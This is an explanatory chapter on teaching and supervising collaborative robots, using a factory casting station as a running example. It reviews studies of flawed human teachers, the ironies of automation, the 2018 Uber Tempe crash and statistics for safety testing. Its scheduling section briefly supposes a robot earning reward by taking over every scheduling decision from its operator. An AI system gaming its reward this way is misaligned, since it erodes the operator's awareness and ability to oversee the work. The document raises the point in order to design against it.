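Learning algorithms often treat the teacher as an "oracle" who always gives the right answer. Gombolay's *Human-Robot Alignment through Interactivity and Interpretability* (2024) calls this assuming a "spherical human", after the joke about a physicist who simplifies a cow to a sphere. The paper cites research in which people did not do what they said they were doing, and in which experts did not follow rules they could put into words. Commercial pilots also flew the same task so differently that it was more practical to learn a separate policy from each one than to pool their data. Gombolay co-authored most of the studies discussed below, so independent teams still need to confirm the proposed remedies.

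One of these remedies deals with teachers whose mistakes are consistent. A car that learns by behavioural cloning, which copies demonstrations, may drift slightly off course into a position its teacher never showed it, where it makes larger mistakes. DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) addresses this by letting the car drive while the teacher turns a steering wheel to show what it should be doing, then training the car on these corrections. DAgger works well with a perfect teacher, but real people tend to turn the wheel too early or too late, and too far or not far enough.

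Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues (2022), in *MIND MELD*, taught a neural network to recognise each person's tendencies and compensate for them. Everyone first steered along with the same recorded drives, for which a planning program had calculated the correct steering at every moment. The network compared the two and summarised each person's habits in a few numbers. It then used those numbers to predict the error in new corrections:

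adjusted correction = person's correction + predicted difference from the right one

If someone habitually turns the wheel 30 per cent too far, for instance, the network should change a correction of 130 degrees to about 100. It also uses the corrections just before and after each moment, so it can adjust for a person who reacts late.

Schrum and colleagues trained the network on 76 people and tested it with another 42, who taught a simulated car to reach a ball without hitting obstacles. The network improved the new participants' corrections by 37.6 per cent on the recorded drives. Cars taught with MIND MELD reached the ball 2.1 times as often as those taught with DAgger and 2.6 times as often as those that copied demonstrations. The advantage over DAgger was greatest for people whose corrections came late.

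Most participants were students, with an average age of about 22, and they all taught in a driving simulator. The method also assumes that a person's habits stay the same. An operator might correct the casting arm 0.4 seconds late in the morning, when the team calibrates the system, but 0.7 seconds late by the end of the shift. If the arm moves at half a metre a second, the system will then misplace her corrections by 15 cm. The specialist could repeat a short calibration during the day, or have people teach only when they are fresh.

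Calibration also requires tasks with a known right answer. A planner can calculate the best path around an obstacle, but not the handover height that suits an operator with a sore shoulder. If the network learned from her colleagues that 100 cm was best, it would correct her preference for 90 cm as a mistake.

### Learning from people with different styles

When people differ without being wrong, the robot can learn what they have in common separately from what is individual. Chen, Jayanthi and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Lifelong Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations*, build on an earlier method that divides each person's reward into two parts:

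reward for one style = shared task reward + reward for that style

During training, the algorithm penalises large style rewards, which pushes anything common to all the demonstrations into the shared reward. At the casting station, the shared reward might cover keeping the casting level and within reach, while one style might favour an approach from the left and another a slower arm. Every operator's demonstrations help the robot learn the task, so a new operator does not have to teach it from scratch.

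The earlier method needed labels saying which demonstration belonged to which style, and had to learn from all the demonstrations at once. The newer method, FLAIR, accepts demonstrations one at a time. It first tries to reproduce a new demonstration by blending the policies it already has. If no blend comes close enough, it trains a new policy and keeps either the best blend or the new policy, whichever matches the demonstration better.

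In three simulated control tasks, blending needed about 78 per cent fewer practice runs than training a new policy. Chen and colleagues then gave FLAIR 100 computer-generated demonstrations based on only five policies. It created 17 styles in one task, 10 in another and 6 in the third, so a style that FLAIR finds may not represent a real difference between people.

FLAIR was also tested on a robot arm that plays table tennis. One person taught it four strokes by guiding the arm, and 28 others each demonstrated their own favourite stroke. The 28 rated the robot's best blend of the four strokes higher than a policy trained from scratch on their demonstrations, for hitting the ball (66.9 against 56.6) and for matching their style (96.6 against 90.0).

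Blending needs care near people and equipment because FLAIR averages the policies' actions. If one operator's arm passes to the left of the fixture and another's to the right, the averaged motion may go through it. FLAIR would probably reject that blend because it resembles neither demonstration, but only after trying it, so the trial should be run in simulation.

The shared part of the reward can also include a mistake that all the operators make. If they all free jams by leaning in past the arm, the algorithm will treat leaning in as part of the task. A specialist who has watched the work can spot this, but nothing in the algorithm's data shows that anything is wrong.

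### Choices that involve risk

Many of these methods use some form of the noisy-choice model, which assumes that people usually pick the option with the better average outcome and that their mistakes are random. This assumption often fails when choices involve risk. According to prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, people tend to give losses more weight than equal gains and to treat small probabilities as larger than they are.

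Suppose the robot places castings in the fixture itself, and the operator chooses between two ways of doing it. The slow way always takes 4 seconds. The fast way usually takes 2 seconds, but one time in 20 it jams and takes 30 seconds in total. The fast way averages 3.4 seconds, so the model predicts that she will prefer it. If she reacts to a 1-in-20 chance as though it were 1 in 10, the fast way seems to average 4.8 seconds, and she will usually choose the slow way.

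The robot can explain her choices only by concluding that a jam bothers her as much as a delay of at least 42 seconds. Suppose the fixture then wears out, so that the fast way jams half the time and the slow way takes 20 seconds. The fast way averages 16 seconds, and she prefers it, because she judges even chances fairly accurately. The robot counts a jam as 42 seconds, gets an average of 22 seconds for the fast way, and wrongly predicts that she will choose the slow way. Assuming that people make more random mistakes would make the robot less certain but would not correct the bias.

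People can also give too little weight to a rare danger that they know only from experience. Leaning in to free a jam saves an operator 110 seconds compared with the written procedure. If it causes an injury once in 10,000 times (an invented figure), a robot that treats her choices as accurate evidence of what she values will infer that she would accept an injury to save about 306 hours of work. More likely, she has never seen anyone hurt. An operator who leans in six times a shift has an 88 per cent chance of getting through 220 shifts without injury.

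A robot that learns how a person weighs health against time during a mission, as in Bhat and Shi's search experiments, could make the same error. The casting team can avoid much of this by asking operators to compare handovers whose results are certain, such as two heights or two speeds. The team should not use the operators' choices to decide how much an injury matters, which is another reason to set a hard limit on serious harm.

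### Helping people to teach better

Most people do not know what a robot needs from a demonstration. Gopalan, Moorman and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Result for Learning from Demonstration*, asked people to teach a robot arm to mix sand, lime and manure for potting plants. The robot could handle new recipes only if its teacher divided the job into reusable steps, and it mattered where they divided it. If someone taught scooping and pouring as a single movement and somebody later moved the pot, the robot would return to where the sand used to be.

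Without guidance, only 10 of 28 people divided the task into steps. After reading instructions, 24 did, but only seven chose steps that would still work when the pots moved. In a second experiment, 12 people read instructions and then watched the robot carry out what they had taught it, with the bowl and the sand in new places. Seven of them then taught it adequately. Of another 12, who watched a video about teaching a related task, only three did. Finally, all 24 watched a video of an expert teaching part of the actual task, and all then succeeded, though the practice they had had by then may explain some of the improvement.

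People who watched the consequences of their teaching, and had also read instructions, did significantly better than they had without any help. Gombolay cites this research as evidence that people can get worse at teaching when they only watch a robot's attempts and have to work out what went wrong, but the scores don't support that, and the experiment didn't test watching alone. Five of the 12 still taught the task inadequately, which suggests that seeing a failure is often not enough. For the casting team, the safest lesson is to show operators an expert teaching the same handover.

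A robot can also give teachers feedback on their habits. In *Reciprocal MIND MELD* (Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and Gombolay, 2023), a system identified how each person's demonstrations in a driving simulator fell short and told them. Their demonstrations clearly improved. The simulated car also learned new tasks better, though that result was only just statistically significant. A person who knows that she reacts late can compensate in situations the system's network was not trained on.

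Another approach is to show people what the robot has learned. Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction*, found that this tends to improve teaching, because people can concentrate on what the robot has not yet learned. In their own study, 12 people taught an arm to assemble a chair. The robot trained several copies of its policy from different starting points and used disagreement between their recommended actions as a sign of uncertainty. In one condition it could alert the teacher on a screen, and in another through a headset and a vibrating wristband. In the third, teachers could only watch how it moved. Participants' ratings of how well the robot learned and how much they trusted it differed significantly between the three conditions, and Habibian and colleagues concluded that the explicit feedback helped.

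This kind of signal can miss mistakes that all the copies share. If every demonstration used dry castings, the copies may all choose the same grip, one that fails with oil, and the robot will signal little uncertainty. Habibian and colleagues also report that more detailed displays can improve people's awareness of the situation but increase their mental workload. An operator holding a casting may be able to notice a vibration at her wrist, but she should not have to study a map of the robot's uncertainty.

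### The people who produce the training data

People who teach robots for a living often control them remotely (teleoperation) with joysticks, a headset or gloves that transmit force, while software records every movement. The laboratory studies above are a poor guide to the strain of doing this all day, because Coroiu and colleagues' sessions lasted up to 15 minutes and Gopalan and colleagues' up to two and a half hours.

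If a demonstration takes 30 seconds and resetting the objects takes 15, a teleoperator can record 560 demonstrations in seven hours, perhaps with raised arms and a headset on. That is more repetitions than the casting operator makes in a full shift. The posture scores that the casting team uses for its operator apply to the teleoperator too. In a simulation by Yazdani and colleagues, posture advice slowed the remote operator down, so paying by the demonstration would give people a reason to ignore it.

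The learning algorithm also affects the teacher's workload. In the driving simulator, participants rated their workload about 8 points lower on the NASA-TLX when they taught with MIND MELD than with DAgger, although they made the same kind of corrections. They may have found it less frustrating to teach a car that improved. Engineers choosing an algorithm should therefore compare the teacher's workload as well as the robot's success rate.

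Strain on the teacher can affect the robot's behaviour. A tired teleoperator may release objects late or stop adjusting a poor grip, and a policy that copies demonstrations will learn to do the same. The team could record the time since the teleoperator's last break with every demonstration, then compare speed, force and failed grasps between early and late ones. If quality drops after 40 minutes, a break at that point protects the teleoperator as well as the data, whereas discarding the late demonstrations would improve only the data.

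### Large datasets and interactive teaching

Many robotics researchers now hope to train general-purpose robots on large collections of recorded demonstrations. Baraka and colleagues worry that this will crowd out research on interactive teaching, in which the person and the robot respond to each other as the robot learns. Their paper came out of three workshops for researchers in interactive teaching, so they are arguing for their own field.

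Baraka and colleagues point out that large language models learn from trillions of examples. A robot that recorded 30 examples a second would need more than 1,000 years to collect one trillion. Demonstrating all of them would take people about 9.3 million hours, or 5,800 people working 1,600 hours each. The researchers add that people's feedback contains mistakes and contradictions, that cleaning it takes a lot of hidden human work, and that many robots will lack the computing power or network connection to learn with very large models.

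Some of these objections are weaker than others. A thousand robots could record 1,000 years of data in one year, and nobody has shown that a robot needs as many examples as a language model. A factory can usually provide a network connection, but a rescue robot in a collapsed building may not have one.

Large datasets also have practical advantages for safety. People can record demonstrations away from a busy production line, and engineers can check them before any robot learns from them. One careful demonstration can train thousands of robots. Many policies trained on demonstrations do well on simulated tasks, but Fan and colleagues found that they often complete them unsafely. Engineers therefore still have to teach safety separately.

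For safety-critical work, the best argument for interactive teaching is that a recorded dataset does not include the people who will stand beside the robot. It cannot show how a particular operator reacts when the arm arrives two seconds early, because nobody had worked with that arm when the recordings were made. But Baraka and colleagues also see a place for large models, and Coroiu and colleagues' review supports combining human teaching with other training. In the studies they reviewed, human feedback alone was not enough to produce a good policy, and researchers often trained the robot in simulation first. The casting team could use a model trained on a large dataset to pick castings out of a bin, and use the operators' limited time to teach the speed, side and timing of the handover.

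Interactive teaching also lets operators change a robot after the specialist has approved it. Baraka and colleagues warn that this blurs responsibility, because harmful behaviour may come from the engineer's design, the operator's teaching or a mismatch between them. A morning-shift operator who is behind schedule might teach the arm to arrive sooner, which could surprise a colleague in the afternoon. The casting team could apply small changes within the hard limits at once for the operator who taught them, and have the specialist review any change before it applies to other operators.

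## Sharing control so that people can notice problems and step in

As operators teach the casting arm more, they have to step in less often. The remaining problems are mostly ones nobody taught it to deal with, and the operators get little practice handling them. A more capable robot can therefore leave its supervisor less able to help, so the team has to decide how much of the work the robot should take over.

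### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes this problem in process plants and aircraft cockpits. Operators are usually left to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Ironically, automation can make this work harder and more important.

Physical skills fade without use. An experienced plant operator reaches a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. After months of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like the beginner. Yet when operators have to take over, something has usually gone wrong, so they need more skill than they would for ordinary work.

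The operator also needs to know the current state of the process. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the plant was doing. In a sudden takeover there is no time for this. The operator also has trouble judging whether the computer has decided correctly, because the company installed it to make better decisions than the operator does.

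Automation can hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose the pads on the casting arm's gripper wear down, and the policy has learned to squeeze harder whenever a casting slips. The operators see normal handovers until the gripper reaches its maximum force and castings start to fall. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously and to monitor for unusual trends. The casting team could log the grip force and call the technician when it has risen by a fifth.

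Bainbridge's argument draws on earlier studies and examples from industry. Testing it requires experiments that vary how much of the work is automated and then make the automation fail.

### More automation, in normal running and after a failure

Human factors specialists often divide automation into four stages, according to which part of a person's thinking or action it replaces. At the casting station, the arm could help with a jam at any of them:

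| Stage | What the arm does |
|---|---|
| Gathering information | Draws attention to a scraping sound from the clamp |
| Analysing it | Reports that the casting is probably badly seated |
| Choosing an action | Recommends backing away before the operator frees the casting |
| Carrying it out | Backs away |

Each stage also has levels of automation. When choosing an action, for instance, the arm could offer several options, pick one and wait for approval, or pick one and act unless the operator objects. The arm is more automated when its automation extends to later stages or higher levels.

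A meta-analysis of 18 experiments tested what happens as automation increases. It used a rank correlation, which is +1 if more automation always goes with a higher result, −1 if it always goes with a lower one, and 0 if there is no consistent pattern:

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance when people have to take over after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 |
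| Workload that people report | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

People performed better with more automation while it worked, but worse when it failed. The workload result was borderline, and individual experiments had conflicting results. The clearest pattern was in an experiment by Li, Wickens and colleagues, who have studied people controlling a simulated robot arm. In that experiment, more automation was consistently associated with better routine performance, lower workload and poorer situation awareness.

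The trade-off was much steeper in the six experiments comparing automation that only analyses information with automation that also chooses actions. The correlation with routine performance rose to +0.68, and the correlation with performance after a breakdown fell to −0.90. The second figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it appears to come from only two experiments. The other four did not test a return to manual work. Still, it fits Bainbridge's argument that people who stop making decisions lose track of the process.

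These correlations are based on ranks, so they don't show how large the differences were in seconds or errors. Most participants were students, and some researchers doubt that results from simple laboratory tasks can predict performance in a complex workplace. The analysis also found no level of automation that had benefits without drawbacks, so "choose a medium level" is not a safe rule.

Whether a robot should act alone or recommend an action and wait depends partly on how often it is wrong. Suppose an arm that clears jams by itself saves 8 seconds per jam compared with one that waits. But when it makes a mistake, an operator who has lost track of what it was doing needs an extra minute to recover. Acting alone then saves time overall only if the arm is wrong in fewer than 13 per cent of jams (8 divided by 60). If a mistake could injure someone, the team should not decide by comparing times.

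### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test automated driving hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat behind the wheel, ready to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and this timeline comes from NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

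| Seconds before impact | Software | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second | Looking down, about to look up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
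| 0.02 | Gives up control | Starts to steer |

Whenever the classification changed, the software ignored the pedestrian's earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing. It was also not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's driver training covered this hazard and drivers told investigators that they routinely encountered such pedestrians.

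Uber intended the one-second delay to prevent violent braking after false alarms. It gave the software time to check the hazard and the driver time to take over. The car covered about 19 metres in that second. Uber was relying on the driver as its main protection in an emergency, but the software did not alert her when the delay began.

Uber had also made her job harder. Five months earlier, it had cut the crew from two people to one, so the remaining operator had to both watch the road and label unusual events on a tablet. It had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking during automated driving, partly because Volvo's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. When Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movement, its braking system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three.

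The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the driver's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by a television programme streaming on her phone. She had looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. Contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and failure to deal with automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a system that rarely fails. Investigators also cited the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

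The driver broke a clear rule, so the crash does not prove that automation made her look away. But Uber's infrequent checks had already caught 18 drivers using phones in less than a year. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that research on ordinary partly automated cars is mixed, though some of the studies it cites found a marked increase in glances away from the road.

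Afterwards, Uber changed the software and the driver's job together. It removed the braking delay, kept Volvo's emergency braking on and put a second person back in the car. A new camera system alerted drivers who looked away for several seconds. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay, although it was now testing at no more than 40 km/h.

### Choosing an assistant's reward from old records

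A robot could vary how much it does, taking over when a person is busy and handing work back when the person has time. To learn this by trial and error, it would have to give people too much or too little help while they worked. In *Formulating Reinforcement Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration Through Off-Policy Evaluation*, Singh, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) tried to design such an assistant mainly from existing records.

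Off-policy evaluation uses data collected under one policy to estimate how another would perform. One version gives more weight to recorded actions that the new policy would choose more often than the old one did. Suppose an old assistant took over the radio in half of all busy moments, and the team earned an average of 10 points when it did and 4 when it didn't. A new policy would take over 90 per cent of the time. Records of the assistant taking over get a weight of 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and the rest get 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. The new policy's estimated average is then 9.4 points, compared with 7 for the old one.

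Over a series of decisions, the weights multiply. Ten decisions with a weight of 1.8 give a combined weight of 357, so a few unusual records can dominate the estimate. Singh and colleagues mainly used another version, which trains a model to predict the total future reward of each action:

value of an action now = reward now + γ × value of the new policy's next action

They first tried it on a simulated spacecraft landing. The actual scores of six policies ranged from −211 to 139, but the estimates all fell between 9,226 and 9,247. The order was roughly right, although the method swapped the top two policies with each other and the bottom two with each other. The method may therefore help a team choose which designs to test, but its estimates should not be read as actual scores.

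In the main task, a NASA flight simulation, a person has to keep a crosshair on a target, watch gauges and warning lights, balance fuel tanks and answer radio calls, all at once. The assistant could take over one of these jobs at a time. Singh and colleagues used records from nine earlier participants to compare six sets of information that the assistant might use as its state. Task information was the most useful, and body measurements such as heart rate and breathing added some benefit. An assistant that used only an estimate of workload did no better than one that acted at random. The researchers chose the task information and the body measurements for the assistant's state.

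They also compared three rewards: one that penalised bad performance, one that rewarded good performance and one that did both. They chose the combined reward, which also subtracted points when the person was idle or the assistant took over a job. These deductions discourage an assistant from doing everything itself.

The method favours the reward that best separates a good policy from a bad one, but such a reward can still omit something important. For example, a reward of one point per casting would easily distinguish a trained arm from one that moves at random, but it would not account for the operator's back. A specialist still has to decide what the candidate rewards should include.

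Nineteen new people then tried the simulation. Each spent one session with an assistant that followed fixed rules and helped only when it estimated that the person was overloaded. In the other session, about half had the learned assistant, and the rest had a version that kept learning as they worked. Lower figures are better throughout:

| Measure | Fixed rules | Learned | Kept learning |
|---|---|---|---|
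| Workload rating during the session (1 to 5) | 2.71 | 2.38 | 2.99 |
| Tracking error (pixels) | 26.2 | 24.1 | 24.7 |
| Failures on gauges and lights | 19% | 16% | 27% |
| Failures on fuel | 5% | 10% | 11% |
| Failures on radio calls | 24% | 26% | 18% |

The learned assistant had the lowest workload rating, but the fixed rules were better at managing fuel, which requires planning ahead. The version that kept learning had the highest workload rating, perhaps because its behaviour changed while people were trying to get used to it. People found all three hard to predict, rating the statement "It's difficult to identify what the AI will do next" between 3.9 and 4.4 out of 5.

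The "robot teammate" in the questionnaires was software that took over parts of a computer task, not a physical robot. Singh and colleagues do not describe a test in which the assistant suddenly failed, so the results cover only conditions in which more automation usually looks good. The lower workload rating could also mean that people were paying less attention.

The old records show how people behaved with earlier assistants, so they cannot rule out that people would gradually monitor a better assistant less closely. Before using this method to choose a policy, a casting team would need to let operators get used to each shortlisted policy and then test how they respond to a staged failure.

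### Who plans the work

A robot can also decide who does each job and when. Gombolay and colleagues ran experiments in which people and a robot fetched parts and assembled small kits. As the robot made more of the scheduling decisions, people became less aware of what their team was doing. They preferred a robot that considered which jobs they liked, but this preference weakened if considering their likes made the team less efficient. The amount of work people received also affected their opinion of the robot.

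These aims can conflict at the casting station. The most productive schedule might have the robot reassign the operator every few minutes. She would understand the plan better if she made it herself, but planning adds to her workload. She might most enjoy walking to the store for castings, but that leaves the fixture empty unless a colleague covers for her.

If the team rewarded the robot only for reducing workload, it could earn reward by making every scheduling decision for her. The robot could instead offer two workable schedules at the start of the shift and let her choose. This would take little time and keep her involved in action selection, the stage where the trade-off was steepest in the experiments on automation. The team should still check her awareness separately, for example by asking her what the arm will do next and which job is running late.

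### Making the next move easy to read

An operator who can tell where a robot arm is going has more time to react. Robotics researchers call motion legible when it lets people work out the arm's destination early, which may require a detour. They distinguish this from predictable motion, in which the arm moves as people expect when they already know its destination, usually along a direct path.

The noisy-choice model can estimate the difference. It assumes that an observer considers a destination less likely if the arm's path so far would be a long way round to it:

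P(destination) ∝ exp(−k × extra distance)

Suppose the arm delivers either to the operator's hands or to a shelf 40 cm to one side, both about 82 cm from its starting point. With an invented k of 0.1 per centimetre, if the arm moves in a straight line to the shelf, an observer is 71 per cent sure of its destination when it is halfway there. If the arm first swings 15 cm further towards the shelf side, the observer is 88 per cent sure at the same stage.

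The detour makes the path 6 per cent longer. At half a metre a second, it adds a tenth of a second to each delivery, or 48 seconds over a shift of 480 castings. The delay would be longer if the wider path brought the arm close enough to a colleague to trigger the separation limit. If every casting goes to the same place, the detour has no purpose and may surprise the operator.

A learned policy may also vary its path from one handover to the next, because several paths earn almost the same reward. The engineer can subtract points for departing from the usual path, but the policy may then lose useful adjustments. *The Effect of Robot Skill Level and Communication* (Lee, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar choice for a robot that played table tennis beside a human partner. The robot used a fixed stroke for each area of the table instead of adapting its stroke to each ball, which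 kept its movements predictable and avoided unsafe paths. At its best, it returned 86 per cent of balls in its own area and 65 per cent in the shared area. The paper doesn't report results for adaptive strokes, so it is unclear whether the fixed strokes lowered these rates.

Their experiment also tested whether the robot should announce its next move. Either partner could return a ball in the shared area. In some rounds, the robot called "Mine" or "Got it" as soon as it detected a ball it would try to hit, leaving the person about 0.6 seconds to decide what to do. Among 42 people, the calls significantly lowered the team's score and made the robot seem less safe.

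The calls hurt the score mainly when the robot played badly. The less skilled version returned only 30 per cent of balls in the shared area, so it often called for balls it would miss. People may also have struggled to process the words on top of everything else in 0.6 seconds. They rarely made calls themselves, and some said there was no need because the robot stopped when they moved to intercept the ball. For a fast handover, the arm's movement is therefore probably a better signal than speech. A spoken message may still help when the operator has several seconds, such as before the arm restarts after a jam.

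### Time to take over

An operator can prevent harm only if she has time to notice the problem, understand it and act. In the Tempe crash, the NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to detect the pedestrian and begin to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Earlier on the same trip, the car had warned the driver that it was about to give up control, and she took the wheel 3 seconds after the warning. This is only one case, but it shows that an alert 0.2 seconds before impact could do little to prevent harm.

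The casting arm can reach the operator, about a metre away, in about a second, so the team shouldn't count on her to stop it, however well they train her. Bainbridge argued that failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response. If designers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, they should not build the system.

Unlike a car or an aircraft, a factory arm can usually stop and wait, which gives the operator minutes to work out what happened. Some robots can't safely do this. An exoskeleton that locks in the middle of a step could make its wearer fall, and the robot that supports patients during breast X-rays cannot simply let go. Designers of these robots have to find a position that is safe to hold before they can ask anyone to take over.

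After the arm stops, the operator knows less about the situation than she would if she had been doing the work herself. The arm could show her the last ten seconds of video, where it was heading and the reading that made it stop. It should also make clear who is in control and stay still until she hands control back.

### Alerts people can use

*An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness* (Ruan, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) tested warnings that identified what had changed. Participants supervised a mobile robot in a mock disaster area while solving unrelated puzzles. They could let the robot follow a planned route or steer it themselves. In one condition, the screen showed scores for radiation, signs of human activity and interference with the robot's laser sensor, and a sound played when a score rose.

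With these scores, the 14 people in the analysis switched control modes faster and reported a lower workload, but they did not find significantly more victims or complete the route significantly more often. The researchers made 12 comparisons without correcting for multiple comparisons. If the comparisons were independent and the scores made no difference, the chance of at least one significant result would still be 46 per cent. Participants had also practised responding to the warnings, so their training may partly explain the faster switching. The experiment supports trying specific warnings, but it does not show that they make a mission safer.

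False alarms limit how many warnings a team can use. Suppose the casting arm has a dangerous grip once in 10,000 handovers, and an alarm detects 99 per cent of these but also sounds in 1 per cent of normal handovers. The operator will hear about five false alarms a shift and a genuine alarm about once every 21 shifts. Only about one alarm in 100 will be genuine, so she would have good reason to start ignoring them.

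Uber's engineers also worried about false alarms, so they delayed braking. The casting arm could instead respond in proportion to the evidence. At the first sign of a poor grip, it could lower the casting towards the shelf without sounding an alert, which would lose a few seconds if the grip turned out to be fine. It would alert the operator only if she needed to do something. The team would also have to test the alert regularly, because people tend not to notice when an alarm that rarely sounds has stopped working.

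### Practice in manual work

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impossible. The final irony she saw was that the most successful automation may need the most operator training. If the arm fails only once a year, its operators don't get the practice that frequent failures would give them, so someone has to arrange it.

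Operators at the casting station free about six jams a shift, so they don't need extra practice at that, but they may never have dealt with a power cut while the arm is holding a casting. The team could rehearse this every few months with a foam casting, after telling everyone it is an exercise. Bainbridge warned against making the automation fail more often to keep people alert, because they would stop trusting it.

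Operators could also load the fixture without the arm for ten minutes a shift. They would carry about ten castings at the normal pace, so the specialist would have to check the extra lifting before approving the practice. The supervisor would also need to lower the output target, or operators would have a reason to skip the practice.

*The ironies of ‘human factors’* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) applies Bainbridge's idea to human factors itself and argues that the field's usual remedies, including training and procedures, can add to the problems they are meant to solve. Bainbridge had already pointed out that companies train operators to follow instructions, then rely on them to think for themselves when the instructions don't fit. The rehearsals should therefore vary. In one, the casting could be stuck in the gripper, and in another, the screen that normally explains the fault could be blank.

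The team could record how long operators take to make the station safe in each rehearsal. If the times get longer over several months while the arm's performance improves, the operators are probably losing the skills they need when the arm fails. The team could then give them back some of the decisions the arm has taken over, such as when to restart after a jam.

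## Testing the trained robot with people and showing that it is safe

Rehearsals test the operators, but the casting team also has to test the arm, ideally with people who had no part in building or teaching it. The team can do this in four stages, each more realistic, slower and riskier than the last.

### From simulated people to the factory floor

Testing starts with simulated operators, because nobody can get hurt and a computer can run a million handovers overnight. The team can make the operators short, slow or distracted, and can stage a jam at every point in the cycle. These operators should differ from the ones used in training, or the test will only show that the policy works with familiar partners. However, a simulated operator does only what somebody programmed. If none was programmed to lean past the arm and free a casting, a million handovers without incident don't show that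 the robot is safe when a person does this. The specialist can compare the simulation with video from the station and correct the most obvious differences.

Virtual reality adds real human reactions. Participants in headsets can turn away or reach too early, and the virtual arm can pass through them, so the team can study failures that it could not stage with a real arm. But participants feel no weight in their hands and know that nothing can hit them, so they may stand closer than they would to a real arm. Virtual reality is good for testing whether people notice and understand a movement, but poor for testing how they grip a casting or how much risk they take.

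The third stage uses the real arm in a copy of the station, first with a dummy, then with foam castings at low speed, and finally with metal ones. Participants can now feel the gripper let go. The copy has to be exact, including the camera positions, because many manipulation algorithms often fail when their viewpoint differs from the one in their training data, as Liu and colleagues point out. The copy lacks the pressure of the job. Participants aren't 12 castings behind at the end of a night shift, so they have little reason to reach past a moving arm.

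Supervised use on site adds the noise, oil, output target and interruptions from colleagues that were missing from earlier tests. The specialist stands by with a stop button while experienced volunteers work with the arm at reduced speed. Someone other than the workers' supervisor should ask for volunteers, because it is hard to refuse the person who sets the rota.

People behave differently when someone is recording them. At a workshop described in the US National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Tara Behrend of Michigan State University spoke of surgical students who performed unnaturally because they feared that an AI training system would record their mistakes. A few weeks of testing on one line will also include very few of the rare events that matter most.

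### How many people a comparison needs

Suppose the team wants to know whether a new policy changes the operators' mental workload. Researchers describe the size of such a difference as d, the gap between two averages divided by the spread (standard deviation) of individual scores. If workload ratings have a spread of 20 points, a gap of 10 points gives a d of 0.5, which by convention is a medium difference. For two separate groups, the number of people needed is roughly:

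people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 per cent chance of finding a difference that does not exist, and the 0.84 to 80 per cent power, which is the chance of detecting a real one. With a d of 0.5, the formula gives 63 people per group, and a small correction for estimating the spread from the data raises this to 64.

| True difference | People in each of two groups | People in total if everyone tries both policies |
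|---|---|---|
| Small (d = 0.2) | 394 | 199 |
| Medium (d = 0.5) | 64 | 34 |
| Large (d = 0.8) | 26 | 15 |

The last column assumes a correlation of 0.5 between each person's two scores. The study needs far fewer participants if each one tries both policies, but habits from one policy can carry over to the other, so half the participants should start with each.

Many robot studies are much smaller, including half of those in the review by Coroiu and colleagues. With 12 people per group, a study would detect a true medium difference only about one time in five. The observed effect size (d) would have to be at least 0.85 to count as significant, so the studies that did detect the difference would exaggerate it. A small study that finds no significant difference also does not show that two policies are equally safe.

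A factory with nine operators cannot run a study of 128 people, but it could let all nine try both policies and look at each person's results. If the new policy makes eight of them more comfortable but gives the ninth a sore wrist, the team should address the sore wrist even if the average result is better.

### What 600 clean handovers prove

In the copy of the station, ten operators each take 60 castings, and the arm makes no harmful contact. If the chance of a harmful contact in one handover is p, the chance of 600 clean handovers in a row is (1 − p)⁶⁰⁰. The team can find the highest risk that is still compatible with this result, at 95 per cent confidence, by setting that chance to 5 per cent:

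(1 − p)⁶⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 0.005

Ten hours of testing without a harmful contact cannot rule out a rate of one in 200 handovers. At 60 castings an hour, that is one harmful contact every 3 hours and 20 minutes, or about two a shift.

Dividing 3 by the number of clean trials is a quick way to get the same answer. The team can also use this rule to work out how much testing it would need. If it tolerates one harmful contact in 50,000 hours, it would have to run the arm for 150,000 hours without one, which would take 85 years at a single station with 220 eight-hour shifts a year.

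Even this is optimistic, because the calculation treats all 600 handovers as independent, and 60 handovers by the same person are much alike. If one operator in ten pulls in a way that makes the gripper respond wrongly, there is a 35 per cent chance that none of the ten participants pulls that way.

### Rules from medical devices

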